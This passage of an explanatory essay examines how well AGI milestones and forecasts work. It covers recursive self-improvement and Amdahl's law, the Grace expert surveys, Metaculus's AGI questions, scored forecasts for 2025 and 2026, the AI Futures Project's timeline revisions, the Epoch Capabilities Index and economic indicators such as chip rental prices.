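Recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does the same, poses a greater challenge to the whole argument. It could begin inside one company, before any of the new AI had spread through the economy. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects it to start within two to ten years. He thinks the resulting models could overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

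They reply that many of those limits lie outside the AI system. Medical treatments need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and a better AI design doesn't make patients respond faster. Some training data may also come only from real work. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman raises the possibility that researchers can't develop AGI in isolation from the real world.

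The research itself may also have bottlenecks. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for the effect of speeding up part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If s is 100, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast when p is 50%, about nine times as fast when p is 90%, and about 50 times as fast when p is 99%. The overall speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of AI research still relies on people, computing power or slow experiments.

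Since 2025, Patel has become much more optimistic about how soon superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will arrive. Earlier in 2026 he would have put it most of a decade away, but in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) said he expected it by 2030. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer.

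Patel's argument from mathematics is better than the OpenAI figure, which measures what researchers used rather than what they discovered. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas. Patel recounts that in the autumn AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that work and care little about new theory.

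The mathematical results have weakened Narayanan's claim about creativity, at least for clearly stated problems. They are weaker evidence about choosing a problem or recognising a bad experiment, where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is more direct evidence, but it covers well-specified tasks. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

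Self-improvement is also hard to define. Narayanan notes that "an AI that built its own successor" could describe a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, a kind of program researchers have had for years. It could also mean AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who work in the field worldwide. Anyone who uses self-improvement as a milestone has to say which they mean, as Cotra does by asking what would happen to research without the human researchers.

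### Warning before the effects

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only after its effects are known. That is too late for anyone who has to prepare. A useful warning has to come early, but it doesn't need to mark a sudden change. A flood authority may issue a warning when a river reaches four metres because that leaves enough time to act, even though nothing about the river changes suddenly at that height. The authority accepts that some of its warnings will be false alarms.

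Their own proposals are consistent with this. In the 2025 essay, they conceded that they could be wrong about self-improvement. They called early warning systems for it important but denied that definitions of AGI could provide them. A few months later, they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. They planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system for detecting when agents cross capability thresholds for real-world impact. They regard crossing such thresholds as necessary for that impact but not always sufficient.

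By 2026 they were calling self-improvement a "milestone" and testing how close AI was to it. In his keynote, Narayanan distinguished self-improvement from humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none of the four implies any of the others. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which an explorer can call by one name from a distance but must tell apart when about to land. On this view, AGI is a poor milestone partly because the term combines several better ones.

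Some AI companies now want to act on capability levels before the effects arrive. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The labs would need an agreed way to measure each step and an independent judge. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a panel, but they dropped the test before the panel had to apply it.

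## Forecasting by milestones: the record and the arguments

Capability thresholds can give warning only if someone can predict roughly when AI will cross them. Researchers and forecasters have published such predictions for years, and enough of them can now be checked to judge their accuracy.

### The expert surveys

The best-known predictions come from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, 352 of whom replied. Respondents estimated when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, with at least 24 people answering for each. They also estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

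Some respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two formats should produce the same forecasts, but the results differed for every prediction. Nobody knew which format was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results.

They combined the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. The group's date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of an event by 2040 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the group's date is 2040, although only one of them would have named that year. People can disagree a lot and still produce a single date. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North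 America.

The table compares some of the 2016 dates with what has happened since.

| Task | Date for a 50% chance | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Late: no robot could do it by then |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | About three years early |
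| Drive a truck | 2027 | Limited driverless services |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best contestants in the Putnam competition | About 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Think up and prove theorems fit for top journals, routinely | About 2060 | Partly met |

The theorem milestone is only partly met because the survey's wording requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and mathematicians had posed most of the problems that AI solved in the autumn of 2026.

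The researchers did fairly well on language, were too optimistic about laundry and were far too pessimistic about mathematics. But the table makes them look more pessimistic than they were. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 has either proved too late or is still undecided, so the fairest test uses the tasks they expected AI to manage soon. They expected it to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

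Other forecasters have also underestimated AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts made in 2022 by 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. The two groups were equally accurate overall and did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

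### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of the researchers when machines could be built to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The estimated date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks.

The researchers surveyed gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance of full automation of occupations only within 122 years, a gap of 77 years. Grace's team later repeated the survey with more tasks and many more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the results of the 2023 round, in which the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap had narrowed only slightly, to 69 years.

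Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do. The researchers may have thought of "every task" as a list of things AI was already learning, while a particular job reminded them of work that wasn't on it. Their answers about their own profession also suggest this. Respondents educated in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, but expected it to take 109 years for the job of AI researcher to become automatable.

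The inconsistency makes it hard to say what experts believe about the distant future. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI could equally quote 2116 from the same survey. Dates for narrow tasks are more useful, because people can picture the task and later check the answer.

### Metaculus's AGI questions

On the forecasting website Metaculus, thousands of people have predicted when AGI will arrive. They assign a probability to each range of dates and can update their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts, and its staff resolve each question by deciding, under its published rules, whether and when the event happened.

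The rules replace the word "AGI" with a list of tests. For the stricter of the two main questions, "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", a single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that allows text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose the machine
- assemble a model car from a kit, using a suitable robot
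- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, replaces the robot with a classic video game and the programming with a school mathematics test.

These rules make a vague idea checkable, but a milestone that combines several tests is harder to reach than any one of them. If each of the four tests had a 90% chance of being passed by a certain date, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be only 66%. The date can also depend on whether anyone tries. AI companies have little reason to connect their best language model to a robot and have it build a toy Ferrari, so the abilities could exist for years before anyone demonstrates them.

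Rules can also go out of date. The easier question refers to a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, but that contest was last held in 2019, so someone now has to decide what its judges would have accepted.

Even professional forecasters can misreport the question a panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented an expert panel's forecasts of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as the probabilities of three scenarios. A reader pointed out that the experts had estimated how likely each scenario was to be the closest match to reality. An expert could give the slow scenario 60% on that question and still expect events to differ from it in many ways. The institute agreed to correct the report.

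### The forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year give quicker feedback. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). During those weeks, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and made that forecast easier for anyone who answered after the announcement.

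Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results. RE-Bench tests machine learning research on a scale where 1 is an expert's score. Cybench tests hacking skills, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
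| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and roughly right on the other benchmarks except Cybench. The forecast for annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was only about half the result. The starting figure was partly out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

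The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If this group underestimated revenue, general scepticism about AI can't explain the error.

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a "yes" counts as 1. These three medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge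 anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its safety framework.

The accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts also did not show whose AGI timelines were right. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted faster benchmark progress than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the benchmarks measure very little of what AGI requires.

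### Cotra's own score

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and published her results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

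Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are nearly due. The table sets four of them beside the latest figures.

| Measure | Cotra's forecast | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | About 80% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $68 billion a year at Anthropic alone, at its third-quarter rate |
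| AI writes a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch | Probably not | Done |

Cotra's time horizon forecast was good, though METR had changed its tasks, as she expected it would have to. She was too cautious about mathematics. Her prediction about papers, in which she was about 80% confident, was one of five about what AI would still be unable to do. She expected to get about one of the five wrong, so a single miss is no evidence that she was overconfident.

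Revenue will probably exceed her forecast again. In July, 80,000 Hours reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. That would still fall within her range of $60 billion (20th percentile) to $300 billion (80th percentile).

She also gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, 5% for AI that outperforms the leading expert in any field, and 2.5% for self-sufficient AI. If none of these happened, that would be weak evidence about her judgement, since she thought each one unlikely. It takes many such forecasts to assess whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate.

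### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts in public. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025), described month by month how AI might automate its own development. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The overall average rises from about 65% to 75% if every prediction, rather than every category, gets equal weight.

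The main milestone they were then trying to date was the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to Cotra's parity, applied to programming. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

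METR's newer data had shown time horizons growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo (2026) had also thought that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the task length to one year. His date therefore changed partly because he revised his view of what the milestone required.

By August they wanted to depend less on time horizons, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version of their model, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

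months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present speed-up and U is the speed-up an automated coder would give. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The fraction is then 19, and growth by that factor takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The next table shows how the answer changes with each estimate.

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 | Date |
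|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Automated coder gives a 32-fold speed-up | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Present speed-up of only 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The last row uses the lowest estimate from METR's second trial with programmers, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. The forecast depends much more on how useful AI already is than on the exact threshold.

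Kokotajlo felt more confident because three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that he and his colleagues may have been unconsciously biased toward what they already believed.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. They estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

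Lifland and colleagues corrected the forecast quickly and published how surprised their model had been, which most forecasters don't do. But they reached no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's figures, the median date for replacing researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date depends directly on METR's estimates, which METR considers very uncertain. Some of the extrapolations use other data. Extrapolating from self-reported productivity gains from AI gives mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Lifland and colleagues still call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts.

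Other forecasters moved their dates at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the revisions, including those of Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that many sceptics remain. People who change their minds after reading the same report don't independently confirm each other's views.

### What dated claims are good for

Milestones with a date and a test make it difficult to misstate later what people expected. In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers gave AI only an even chance of matching the best Putnam contestants by about 2050, though in 2026 it is easy to say that competition mathematics was always going to suit AI.

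Scores also reveal patterns a forecaster may miss. Cotra learned from hers that she was underestimating revenue, and could allow for that the next year. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how bold the predictions were. Forecasters who attach probabilities, as Cotra does, are easier to judge.

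Milestones can also give warning if forecasters say beforehand what should happen along the way. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt restated this as a falsifiable claim, gave it about a 6% chance, and wished Anthropic had predicted earlier stages too. With those predictions, a government or a rival company could have checked in mid-2026 whether events were on course, instead of waiting until the deadline.

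### Objections to milestone forecasts

AI tends to pass proxy tests early, because developers can train it on whatever is easy to score. Greenblatt had expected that when results were cheap and easy to check, AI could handle programming tasks about four times as long as METR's. Redwood Research now puts the ratio at around 20. A forecaster who sees AI pass a proxy test may therefore wrongly conclude that it will soon be able to do everything else.

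The objection is a good one against relying on a single test, but forecasting several kinds of milestone together makes it much weaker. If AI wins the Putnam decades earlier than forecast but does laundry later than forecast, the difference shows where progress is fast. A proxy that is met early can also be a real warning, as the Putnam was for research mathematics.

Unforeseen obstacles are harder to deal with, since forecasters can't list them. Forecasters can account for them by choosing a milestone defined by its outcome, such as a company preferring to lose its programmers rather than its AI. Anything that still makes the programmers necessary would delay this milestone, whether or not a forecaster thought of it. But such milestones are difficult to observe, as Cotra found with her own thresholds.

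Forecasters can also add time for the unknown, but doing so may be a mistake. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's model predicted a "superhuman coder" in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026, he was glad he had chosen the later date. By November, he expected AI to replace human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. If that happens, both dates will have been too late, and the extra time will have made his forecast worse.

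Definitions matter more as the event gets closer. Cotra warned on Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the wait. If one version is two years away and a stricter one is six, the stricter definition triples the wait, but adding four years to a fifty-year forecast would hardly matter. Cotra herself gave automated AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance.

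Her warning is a reason to publish dates for several definitions, as she does, since the gaps between the dates are also forecasts. Changing a threshold doesn't always change the forecast much. Raising the automated coder's speed-up threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's forecast, because the model assumes steady exponential growth. The problem is with definitions that require AI to do everything. In the discussion of his essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a precise definition can make the forecast depend on the last 1% of remote jobs. Clients or the law might reserve these jobs for people, which has little to do with AI's effect on the world. A threshold of 90% or 95% of remote jobs would avoid much of this problem.

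Even a well-defined milestone may not have the expected effect. SWE-bench scores rose for years, but they didn't measure what share of the fixes maintainers would accept. Forecasts of capability alone can't test the link between a milestone and its expected effect, so the best response is to forecast the effect separately. Someone who thinks automated coders will transform the software industry could predict how much firms' software output will rise within two years of the coders' arrival, and what it will be if they don't arrive. If the first prediction fails after AI reaches the milestone, the supposed link was wrong.

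### Indices instead of milestones

A milestone is either reached or not, so it gives little information in between. An index changes with every new model. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks, using this formula for a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses for time horizons. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

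The index has clear advantages for forecasting because it doesn't depend on any single benchmark and can place old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. According to 80,000 Hours, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

But its units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later rescaled the index so that the same model scored 150. So a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. The gaps between scores also depend partly on the formula, because another S-shaped curve could fit the results about as well and space the models differently. And researchers design new benchmarks to separate the current models, so a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

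Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 1, 2 and 3 on one index and 2, 4 and 8 on another. Both indices rank the models identically, but progress looks steady on the first and accelerating on the second. Without a reason to prefer one scale, nobody can say whether AI progress is accelerating.

A milestone avoids part of this problem. If the third model is the first that can run a café at a profit, the date of that milestone is the same whichever index is used. The choice of index still matters when extrapolating to a milestone that AI has not yet reached, because a trend that is straight on one index is curved on the other.

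The two approaches can also be combined. Cotra forecast an Epoch index of 169 for the end of 2026, up from 154, and calculated that this corresponded to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. She expected the real score to be a little lower than that because progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark. With such a translation, readers of an index forecast at least know what the forecaster expects AI to do.

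### Economic indicators

Revenue, prices and employment have meaningful units, and forecasters can use them without settling whether they measure intelligence. Their usual weakness is that they lag, as national productivity figures do.

Some economic measures respond much faster. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, had fallen as newer chips arrived. After coding agents became popular in December 2025, it rose 50% in about half a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Rental prices can show rising demand long before GDP does, although a shortage of new chips would also push them up.

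A precise measure can still be a poor guide to what people want to know. The survey question about the most important national problem was meant to track public concern about AI. Lifland and colleagues call their forecast of the answers their biggest error, but they also suspect the question was the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent in public debate than the poll suggested. People who worry a good deal about AI can still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

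Revenue is more closely connected to what AI can do, and the AI Futures Project uses it as one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. In its data, the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch index. It is hard to decide how much revenue would indicate an automated coder, because prices, competition and chip supply also affect what an AI company earns.

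Short-term growth rates are especially unreliable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. 80,000 Hours calculated that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal the whole world's GDP in early 2028. Fortune reported that revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it by less than five in a year.
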